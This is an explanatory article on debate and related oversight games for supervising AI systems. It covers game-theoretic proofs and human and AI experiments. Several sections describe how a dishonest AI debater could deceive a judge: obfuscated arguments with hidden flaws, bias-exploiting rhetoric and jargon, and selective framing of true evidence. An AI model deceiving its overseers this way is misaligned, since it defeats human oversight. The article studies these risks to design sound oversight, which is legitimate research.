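# Whether people play honest strategies in debate and other oversight games

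## What does it mean to play honestly in an oversight game?

An oversight game is a set of rules and rewards through which a less informed judge tries to get correct answers from better-informed players. Around 2018, computer scientists began to propose such games as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, a problem called scalable oversight. The proposals rest on the premise that, under the right rules, a player does best by telling the truth. Researchers have since tested the games with both people and machines, and economists have run their own experiments on rules under which truth-telling should be the best strategy.

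Supervision is fairly easy when the supervisor can recognise a good answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that people can demonstrate some tasks and can at least judge the results of others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but that an answer may also contain a flaw too subtle for any human judge to notice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy as an example of a task that is hard to judge, since a judge might wait years to see who was right. The common method of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a system's outputs and trains the system to earn high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the system will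 learn merely to sound truthful.

The term "oversight game" is used in different ways. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) apply it to debate, the party game Mafia and a contest over hidden backdoors in computer code. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the human is also a strategic player and decides when to oversee. Honesty is at issue in a narrower set of games, in which a player knows more than the judge and is rewarded according to what the judge concludes.

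### Debate, consultancy and recursive checking

In debate, as Irving and colleagues define it, two players see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the player who gave the most true and useful information. One player's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of either point, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left to experiment.

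In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for an answer that the experimenter has picked, right or wrong. The judge can ask questions but hears no rebuttal. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate, assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and meant it to represent a worst case of training by human ratings. Ordinary chatbots are not told to argue for wrong answers half the time, though, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder consultancy that does not force the adviser to defend false answers. Debate may therefore outperform the harsher version without outperforming the milder one.

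Recursive checking splits the judge's job into pieces or applies one check to another. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers into a result that the system learns from. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which simpler AI agents help a person evaluate a more capable one. Somebody judging a machine-written novel might get a plot summary from one helper and a grammar check from another. Whether the helpers' small mistakes would grow into large ones was still an open question. People can also judge a critique of a critique, as in the experiments in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). The incentive to lie differs between these designs. An independent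 copy that answers one subquestion has no side to defend, whereas a debater answering the same subquestion has a reason to favor its side's answer to the main question.

### Honest strategies

A strategy is a plan for playing the game, and the honest strategy is to defend the answer one believes correct with arguments one believes sound. A debater who misreads the evidence and sincerely defends the wrong answer has played honestly, though she may still mislead the judge. Supporting the right answer with a statistic one knows is bogus is dishonest, even if the judge reaches the right verdict. The alignment team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its 2025 research agenda that debate currently targets correctness, not honesty, and lists a formal definition of honesty among its open problems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) draws attention to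 a further problem, players who frame truthful evidence to steer how the judge interprets it.

Experimenters mostly measure something simpler, the honest win rate, which is the share of contests between a correct and an incorrect answer that the defender of the correct answer wins. They can measure it without anyone choosing to be honest. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, both debaters choose what to defend, so neither has to lie. Michael and colleagues instead assigned the sides, so one debater always argued for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one. A participant who argues well for an assigned wrong answer is following instructions, so her performance is evidence of how well lying works but not of whether she would choose to lie.

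In game theory, a best response is the strategy that works out best for a player given what the others are doing. On a road where everyone else drives on the left, driving on the left is a best response, and since no driver gains by switching alone, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium. So is everyone driving on the right. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do. Neither side of the road is dominant, because the better side depends on where everyone else drives. Rules are incentive compatible when, according to theory, truthful play is in each player's interest. The term covers both rules under which truthful play is dominant and rules under which it is in a player's interest only if the others are truthful too. Under the second kind, players have to trust that the others will be honest before they can count on honesty being in their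 own interest.

### A debate for ten dollars

Suppose that two debaters, Ana and Ben, know the answer to a question and a judge does not. The question has one true and one false answer, and the winner of the debate gets $10. Each debater decides privately which answer to defend. If they choose the same answer, a coin decides who gets the money. If they differ, the one who defends the truth wins with probability q. Ana's average winnings are then:

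| | Ben defends the true answer | Ben defends the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana defends the true answer | $5 | q × $10 |
| Ana defends the false answer | (1 − q) × $10 | $5 |

If Ben tells the truth, Ana gets $5 by agreeing with him and (1 − q) × $10 by lying. If Ben lies, she gets q × $10 by contradicting him and $5 by lying too. Her gain from honesty is (q − 0.5) × $10 in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do. Honesty is her only dominant strategy when q is above one half, and lying is her only dominant strategy when q is below one half. When q is exactly one half, both pay the same.

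At q = 0.6, Ana earns $1 more on average by telling the truth than by lying: $5 instead of $4 if Ben is truthful, and $6 instead of $5 if he lies. At q = 0.4, she earns $1 less by telling the truth: $5 instead of $6 if Ben is truthful, and $4 instead of $5 if he lies. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she ends up with either $10 or nothing and her choice affects only her chance of winning.

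Ben faces the same table. In equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth if q is above one half and both lie if it is below. Each expects $5 in either case, so a pair of honest debaters earns no more than a pair of liars, and the incentive works only on a debater who considers switching alone. The judge sees them agree whether they are lying or telling the truth, so their agreement is reassuring only if q is above one half, which the judge cannot learn from it.

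Real debates have more than two possible answers and involve long exchanges of argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) showed that in its formal model, the choice of answers still reduces to a table of this kind, provided that both players then argue as well as possible and the rules treat them alike. Each pair of answers has a value, and swapping which player gives which answer reverses its sign. Subtracting $5 from every cell of Ana's table gives it the same property.

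The value of q may change with the judge, the set of questions or the pair of debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses one reason, which is that a human may check a claim incorrectly. An average q can also hide differences between questions. If q is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, the honest win rate is 0.6, and always telling the truth earns an average of $1 more per debate than always lying. But if Ana can tell which questions have a q of 0.3, she does better still by lying on those, where a lie earns an average of $2 more than the truth.

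So far Ana has known the true answer without doing any research. Suppose instead that finding it takes c dollars' worth of her time, while making up a plausible falsehood takes none. Honesty then gains her (q − 0.5) × $10 − c, so at q = 0.6 a dollar's worth of reading cancels the gain. If the reading costs $2, honesty pays only when q is above 0.7. A bigger prize helps because it raises the reward for honesty without adding to the reading. With $100 at stake and q = 0.6, honesty is worth $10 before costs. Research is worth less if Ana would otherwise pick an answer at random, since half her guesses would be true anyway. With a $10 prize and q = 0.6, it is then worth only 50 cents, as long as a lucky guess is as easy to defend as a researched answer.

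Theorists worry about the same burden on a much larger scale. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) redesigned the rules of debate because the original version could require an honest player to work through a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. UK AISI still lists obfuscated arguments as an obstacle. These are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, so a dishonest debater can easily construct a lie that is extremely hard to refute.

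### Whether honesty pays, and whether anyone acts on it

Ana's example raises three separate questions: whether honesty earns more than lying, whether the players know this, and whether they then choose honesty. The prize, the cost and q determine whether honesty earns more, but not what Ana believes. If q is 0.6 and she thinks it is 0.4, she will lie and lose $1 a debate while believing she gains $1. She would learn of her mistake slowly, because she would need to see roughly a hundred debates with opposing answers to distinguish a win rate of 0.6 from even odds by the usual statistical standard. She would learn nothing from debates in which both sides agree, so a population of honest players could lose track of why honesty earns more. *AI safety via debate* describes a version of this for machines in training, where both agents become honest, stop being able to expose a lie, and then lose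 for a while to one that goes back to lying.

Knowing the odds does not determine what a player does either. Suppose q is 0.4, Ana knows it, and she would give up $1.50 to avoid lying. She will tell the truth, although it costs her a dollar. An experimenter who saw only her honesty might conclude that the rules reward truth when they actually punish it. Theoretical incentive compatibility therefore needs a behavioural counterpart. Rules are behaviourally incentive compatible if real people tell the truth under them, and do so more when they know the incentives. The second condition screens out cases like Ana's, since telling people that q is 0.4 gives them no reason to become more honest.

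Most experiments with assigned sides estimate q, so they address only whether the game rewards honesty. A favourable estimate matters because, as Irving and colleagues explained, if the honest debater wins against any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. This reasoning requires the honest debater to beat skilled liars. It also requires the training to work, which UK AISI treats as a separate claim. A developer who relies on debate would have to show that the game rewards correct answers when the systems play well, and separately that training has taught them to play well.

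### Why people have stood in for AI players

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments in which people play the debaters, partly because language models at the time could not sustain a real debate. They also thought much of the uncertainty was about the human judge, whose biases researchers can study without machine learning. Four years later, Michael and colleagues still chose people for their main experiment, recruiting members of New York University's debate team as proxies for future, more powerful AI. When GPT-4 argued instead, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, and suggested that the model might not yet argue or deceive well enough for a difference to appear.

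People are imperfect substitutes for AI debaters. Irving and colleagues expected people to have an inclination towards truth that a machine might lack, so they recommended assigning one debater in advance to lie. But the person assigned to lie may not be good at it. Irving and Askell cautioned that experts may have practice only in telling the truth about their subject. An inept liar raises the honest win rate for reasons that would not hold against a trained AI system.

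The technical obstacle of 2019 has largely gone. In the experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), language models learned through debate, with a weaker model as judge. The judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, however, and a human judge might fail in other ways. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters and collected 507 decisions from human judges. They also assigned the sides and required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. Developers had tuned the model to be truthful, so without that requirement the two copies might have drifted towards the same position.

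## Is honesty the best strategy under the rules of debate?

Theorists have proved that honesty is the best strategy in several versions of debate if the players and the judge meet certain conditions. The proofs assume that players choose whichever strategy earns the highest reward, so they don't show whether real players would choose honesty. The conditions have changed considerably since 2018, mainly because the first proof required far too much of the honest player.

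### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The central proof in *AI safety via debate* assumes debaters who can compute anything and replaces the human judge with a fast, simple algorithm. One of its examples is a dispute over how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Suppose the limit is 16. There are six such primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks the second claim because it is false. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again picks the second claim. She then claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, Alice says the prime is 15, and the judge divides 15 by 3 and rules for Bob.

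Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute over more than 10³⁰ numbers takes only about 100 rounds. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up and tests one number at the end, so she never has to count the primes. If Alice had said six, she could have split her total truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

A similar game exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns belongs to this class. A judge who could only check finished solutions could only handle problems in NP, such as sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to verify. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE. The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the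 number of bits she must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

None of this proves anything about people. The theorem allows the judging algorithm to be chosen to suit the problem, but a human judge can't be designed that way. Irving and colleagues offered the complexity results only as analogies, and hypothesized that the best play before a human judge would produce honest information far beyond what she could work out herself. They also noted that if Alice and Bob argue about how a coin landed and nobody can show the judge the coin, honesty gives neither of them an advantage.

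Bob's part in the prime-counting game is also much harder than the judge's. To find out which half of the range Alice miscounted, he has to count the primes himself. A debater with unlimited computing power can do this easily, but any real debater will eventually face a question on which he can't tell which half is false.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a very large number that is the product of two primes. One debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. A quick mathematical test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false, but to identify it he would have to factor the number, a task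 so hard that RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do it. Alice has made an obfuscated argument, a kind that had already appeared in debates between people.

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 redesign by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, takes this opportunity away from her. In its basic form, Alice writes out her complete argument in steps that a human could check, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can go through the steps one by one, so Alice cannot hide a flaw from him. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

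The 2023 paper also covers judgments that vary from rater to rater. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her figure. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, the same odds Ana had at q = 0.6, and repeating the debate improves those odds.

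A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. With the constants in the published rules, settling one disputed judgment would take roughly 20 million ratings, even if shifts in the ratings had no more than a one-for-one effect on the conclusion. People who write such proofs seldom try to make the constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer. The requirement to write everything out is harder to avoid. A programmer defending her code this way would have to document how and why every piece of it works before a reviewer had asked about any of it. Some true conclusions may also have no written argument that a person could check in full.

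### Estimating instead of finding

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) brings back the splitting of claims but no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judges the last and smallest one. In each round, Alice earns money if Bob's new figures conflict with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses money if they conflict in the other direction. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise each round.

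Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which one it is. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she again hides one flaw among ten in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She can earn very little from errors this small, so obscuring the argument no longer helps her. If Bob lies instead, he must eventually either return to the truth, and so contradict himself, or contradict the human judge at the end. If Alice has told the truth throughout, she collects her money at that point, when the stakes are high enough to cover her earlier losses.

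Bob can effectively attack honest arguments by assigning somewhat low probabilities to many subclaims at once. The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A 100-step mathematical proof in which every step must hold has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong in the worst case. The July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the main theorem that came from the first preprint's incorrect definition of stability.

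If the truth has only unstable arguments, an honest Alice can lose. Beth Barnes, who wrote the 2020 account of obfuscated arguments, raised this objection in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She had always understood the problem as distinguishing sound but intricate arguments from obfuscated ones, and rules that reject both don't solve it. She suggested unsupervised translation as a case where a debater may know the answer but have no compact argument for it. Irving agreed with her that the new theorem should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

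### When Bob has to adapt to Alice

Under prover-estimator rules, how well lying works depends on Bob's probabilities. In the proof, Bob arrives at good probabilities by adapting to Alice. In effect, he repeatedly uses her own strategy against her until she can't tell his estimates from the truth. This works only if her strategy is fixed first.

Game theorists call such an arrangement a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and chooses a best response. A supermarket is the leader if it sets its prices knowing that the shop across the road will see them and respond. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that gives it the best outcome, given how the follower will respond. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium of their game, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if she can nearly always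 find a stable argument whose parts she knows how to answer.

"Nearly all" allows for some lies because the guarantee is an average over questions. Like Ana's average q, it can hide questions on which a debater does better by lying. Honesty also isn't a dominant strategy here. An honest Alice with a stable argument is guaranteed a small gain whatever Bob does, but the theorem doesn't rule out a larger gain from lying to a Bob who hasn't adapted. She can conclude that honesty is her best strategy only if she believes Bob has adapted.

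Bob needs to know how Alice plays, and even then he can't use the proof to find a good strategy, because every step compares his estimates with the true answers. The proof shows only that such a strategy exists and isn't vastly more complicated than hers. The bound on his effort also grows at least eightfold with every subclaim that Alice adds to a round, so the rules suit arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

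### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which Bob doesn't need to know how Alice plays, or even which of her claims are true. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either wins immediately by showing that her argument is too fragile, or draws a subclaim at random for the next round.

In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she claims that 66 support her. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random, without reading the rest, and he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. More generally, if she claims two thirds of the papers and at most half support her, her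 false claims cover at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the two thirds she claimed.

If Alice claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, one false claim is enough to overturn her majority. Bob's random draw then has as low as a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain.

If a single paper is still too much for the judge to assess, Alice splits the claim about that paper in the same way. Suppose every debate has three splits and she claims two thirds support each time. Bob follows the lie with a probability of at least 1/4 at each split, so the probability that he ends on a false claim small enough for the judge to assess is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. A liar may therefore avoid being caught in a single run with a probability as high as 63/64. Repeating the debate n times reduces this to at most (63/64)ⁿ, which is 5% at about 190 runs.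 The table compares this with other claims.

| Papers claimed in support at every split | Chance of catching a lie, one split | Chance per run, three splits | Runs for 95% detection, three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | at least 1/2 | at least 1/8 | about 23 |
| 66 of 99 | at least 1/4 | at least 1/64 | about 190 |
| 50 of 99 | at least 1/50 | at least 1/125,000 | about 374,000 |

Judging every final claim in a tree of this size would take 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 judgments. Random drawing saves nearly all of that work when Alice claims a comfortable majority, but much less when she claims a bare one, so the rules limit how fragile her argument can be. For any argument, Bob can calculate how to spread his random draws to get the highest chance he can guarantee of hitting a lie. The argument's fragility is one divided by that chance, and is equivalent to ρ in the definition of stability.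 Li and colleagues measure it by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. If the limit is 4, Alice may claim 66 papers, but she loses immediately if she claims 50.

Neither player now has to predict the other. If Alice's answer is true and she has a sturdy enough argument for it, she wins every run, whatever Bob does. Bob's random draws catch a false answer with at least the calculated probability, regardless of how Alice plays. These guarantees hold for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues therefore describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both sides. For Bob this is strictly true only in the long run, because in a single run he would do better to go straight to the lie if he knew where it was.

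Better rules of the same kind are unlikely to reduce the number of judgments much further. Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on that number for every method that treats human judgment as a black box, where players can ask for verdicts but can't inspect how the judge reaches them. With three splits and a fragility of 4 at each, Bob and the judge together need at least 61 judgments to pass every honest Alice and catch 95% of liars, which is about a third of the 190 runs above.

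The limit on fragility can make an honest report lose. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so that Alice is right, and a single split is enough for the judge. If she reports 50, she loses for certain. If she exaggerates and reports 66, her argument passes the fragility test, and Bob's draw exposes one of the 16 false claims only 24% of the time. Over ten runs, Bob would catch her 94% of the time, but an honest report would still lose. The claim that honesty is dominant therefore applies only where there is a sturdy argument for the truth and Alice can find it.

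### What an experiment has to test

All of these proofs treat human judgment on the small final questions as the standard of truth, so they guarantee the answer that people would reach after very long and careful reflection. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, the wrong answer wins no matter how often the debate is repeated. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who find every negative-sounding claim improbable, and suspected that Alice could exploit this because she writes the subclaims and picks among them. Irving accepted that such a bias could break the scheme, and gave people's optimism about new safety methods as a realistic example. In their slides on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list biased judgments among the problems for future work.

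Random errors also make it harder to tell whether a debater is honest. If a judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice has only a 15% chance of winning all of her 190 runs, so if one loss were enough to condemn her, she would be condemned 85% of the time. The organisers could compare her losses with the number expected from errors alone, but they would need roughly 800 runs to tell an honest Alice from a lying one with 95% reliability. An experiment should therefore measure how often judges are right about the final small question, separately from how often the better answer wins the debate.

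The players also have to find the honest move. Alice needs a sturdy argument, and the most natural way to build one is to collect independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving wonder whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence, could tell whether they are independent. Bob's task is much easier under the newest rules, where he only has to understand how the argument fits together, than under prover-estimator rules, where he must know as much as Alice. Irving warned that if Alice is much stronger, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against. A contest between an expert and a novice is therefore a poor test of the prover-estimator theorem, because it violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

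Even accurate players could still frame the truth selectively, the problem raised in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

Finally, the reward for honesty has to be large enough to notice. Suppose Alice gets $10 for winning one run of the game with three splits and a fragility limit of 4. If she is honest and has a sturdy argument, she always earns the $10. If she lies, she may still earn $9.84 on average, so honesty is worth as little as 16 cents, which might not make up for a few minutes of research. If she instead gets the $10 only for winning all of 190 runs, honesty is worth about $9.50, but somebody has to judge all 190. Bob always loses to an honest Alice, so if he is paid only for catching lies, he will earn nothing from honest opponents and may stop looking. An experimenter would have to plant some false answers to give him a reason to keep checking.

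## How can an experiment show that players choose honesty?

To show that players choose honesty, an experimenter has to find out how well lying would work and then let the players choose whether to lie. Most debate experiments have dealt only with how well lying works. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell ask whether, for a given task and judge, the winning debate strategy is honest. The judge matters because they suspected that debate would correct the mistakes of judges above some level of ability and magnify those of judges below it, and they didn't know which side of that level people were on. A result for trained judges might therefore not hold for untrained ones.

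Irving and Askell also warned against picking debaters at random, because people who haven't practised lying can make honesty look stronger than it is. Suppose that nine in ten debaters are clumsy liars who win 20% of their debates against an honest opponent, and that one in ten is a skilled liar who wins 60%. The honest side then wins 76% of debates overall. But if players could practise, they would copy the skilled liars, and the honest side would win only 40%. Irving and Askell suggested training debaters, letting them practise against each other and keeping those who win most. Even so, somebody may later find a better lie, and a new task may require new training.

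A skilled liar can sway a judge without better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI debaters argued over who was guilty in detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. The experimenters rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to fix the judge's attention on an early point. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. A shift of that size in the liar's favour would reduce an honest win rate of 0.55 to about 0.46. The estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points), and no single style had a statistically significant effect. The experimenters also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller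 effect.

### What makes a good test question

Irving and Askell listed nine criteria for a debate task. Among them, the experimenter must know the true answer to score the result. The false answer must be plausible, or the honest debater would win even with a poor judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, who otherwise wouldn't need them. A complete proof of the answer must be too long for the debate, so that the honest debater can't write it out. Michael and colleagues pointed out that in their debates about short stories, debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the entire story.

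The judge must also be able to check some facts, and the liar's manner should not reveal the lie. The experiment needs enough questions, judges and debaters to produce a statistically useful result. Ideally, the task should also test a known human bias and resemble the work people want AI systems to do, but neither is essential.

These criteria conflict with each other. For instance, experts may disagree about a question that has a plausible false answer. None of the nine criteria requires debaters to choose their own answers, because Irving and Askell planned to make one debater lie.

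### The pixel game

Their simplest example is a game that OpenAI put on a prototype website in 2018. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles to show where things are, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph during the game, which is the only information they can't fake.

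The judge can learn more than the colour of the one pixel that is revealed. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can conclude that she is right. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye, and Bob answers that the green is a blade of grass. She can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to invent an explanation for that too, and the disagreement narrows until revealing one pixel settles it.

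*AI safety via debate* reports that in informal games where people debated about a picture, lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, and the honest player usually won. A year later, Irving and Askell doubted that this result would carry over to AI. A judge could ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for an honest person but hard for a human liar, who has to invent consistent details at that speed. The honest player would then win because of a human limitation that a machine might not share.

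Programs that search for the best moves avoid this problem. In another experiment in *AI safety via debate*, two such programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could win on any wrong digit without naming one first. With four pixels and the honest side moving first, the same rule change lowered the honest side's win rate from 83.8% to 51.0%. A later version, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, calculates perfect play on images of 36 cells. Experiments like these come closer to testing the winning strategy, but a classifier is no substitute for a human judge, and the programs couldn't choose their sides.

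### The expert debates

Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts at OpenAI, with a layperson as judge. One question was whether PP and BPP, two classes of computing problem, are probably equal. Both classes concern computers that make random choices. For a problem in BPP, the computer must be right much more often than wrong, while for PP, slightly more often is enough. To hide any signs of lying, the debaters wrote the transcript with little input from a layperson and then showed it to several others. Even the layperson who had been present picked the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding.

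In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer could find inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". Both held the same view, but one had to defend the false claim that a fast method exists. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. The first judge and the people who read the transcript afterwards all identified the honest debater.

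Irving and Askell offered this single debate as an illustration, not as data. The question had no proven answer, and the live judge might have picked up on facial expressions and then asked questions that influenced later readers. The two debates show that lying can look effective because a judge misunderstands the question, and that honesty can look effective because a judge notices signs of lying. Experimenters can check for misunderstanding by asking judges to explain the question before they give a verdict.

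### How the designs compare

An experimenter who wants to study the choice of honesty has several decisions to make, and each limits what the results can establish.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | How often the correct answer wins when someone argues against it | Whether anyone would choose to defend it |
| Chosen sides | Which answer players prefer to defend | How well the lies that nobody chose would have done |
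| Flat pay | How honest players are when winning earns nothing | How they respond to a reward |
| Pay for winning | What players do under the rules of debate | Whether money or conscience led them to it |
| Pay for correctness | Whether players can find the right answer | Whether the judge's verdicts reward it |
| Players know the honest win rate | Whether they act on the incentive | What they would do on their own beliefs |
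| Players don't know it | What they do on their own beliefs | Whether those beliefs are right |
| One debate each | What people do at first | What practised players do |
| Many debates each | Whether play moves towards the answer that pays | Whether learning or reputation explains the change |

Free choice makes the honest win rate hard to measure. If 95% of debaters independently choose the truth and there are two possible answers, only 9.5% of pairs disagree, so it takes about 1,050 pairs to get 100 debates between a right and a wrong answer. The people who choose to lie are also likely to be those who expect to get away with it, so their success is weak evidence of how others would do. Both are reasons to measure the win rate with assigned sides first. In their literature review, Carro and colleagues mention one earlier variation, by Kenton and colleagues in 2024, in which debaters chose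 their position, but those debaters were language models.

The right scoring depends on whether debaters are assigned their sides or choose them. Michael and colleagues ranked debaters on separate leaderboards for defending correct and incorrect answers, and asked them to maximise their average in each role. This gave debaters assigned a wrong answer a reason to argue well for it. If debaters chose their sides, the same scoring would remove the incentive for honesty, because liars would compete only with other liars. Paying debaters for correctness is also a problem, because the experimenter, who knows the answer, would be rewarding the truth directly. No supervisor could do that on a question whose answer nobody knows. Paying judges for correctness is less of a problem, since it encourages them to take care. Liu and colleagues paid their judges $4.50 plus 50 cents for a correct verdict.

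If players don't know the honest win rate, the experimenter should ask them to guess it. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether players chose honesty because they judged the odds correctly or because they misjudged them. To study the effect of knowing the rate, the experimenter can tell it to a random half of the players. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar design, in which people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The experimenters randomly varied whether participants saw two competing arguments and whether they knew about the incentives.

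In theory, repetition shouldn't matter. *AI safety via debate* points out that players in a zero-sum game can do no worse by treating each round as separate. But people may build a reputation with a judge who recognises them, so a repeated experiment needs anonymous players and new pairings. Michael and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each debate, which lets players learn which strategies work, though they noted that AI debaters in real use might not get this feedback. Players would also learn slowly if most of them were honest. If 95% chose the truth, Ana would need to play honestly in about 2,000 debates to face 100 dishonest opponents and learn her odds of beating them.

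Any experiment with human debaters risks favoring the honest side through signs of lying, such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time needed to invent something. Releasing written statements after a fixed delay would remove most of these signs and still let the judge ask questions.

### A direct test

A direct test could have two stages. In the first, the experimenter assigns the sides, lets debaters practise both roles and pays them for winning. This gives the honest win rate, called q in Ana's example. If q is near 0.6, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 370 debates.

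Researchers disagree somewhat about how high q should be. Irving and Askell thought it might be enough to show that one kind of debate is reliably better than another, because a comparison may carry over to future AI better than an absolute success rate. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Beth Barnes preferred to ask whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. She was concerned that detecting a small advantage takes so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that the standard should be high and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

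A debater's choice of side depends on the value of q, the honest side's chance of winning, not on how much q has improved. If new rules raise q from 0.3 to 0.45, lying still wins more often. If debate works well, testing for a high q can take relatively few rounds. If the honest side wins 59 debates in a row, the experimenter can be 95% confident that q is above 0.95.

In the second stage, new pairs of debaters learn the true answer and a plausible false one. Each privately chooses which to defend, and the winner gets $10. Before choosing, a random half of the debaters learn that the correct answer won 60% of earlier debates against a wrong one. The others read an equally long message about something irrelevant, such as how long those debates lasted. If two debaters choose the same answer, they should still have to argue for it or wait. Otherwise, people in a hurry might choose the truth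 because they expect their opponent to choose it too, which would let them skip the debate.

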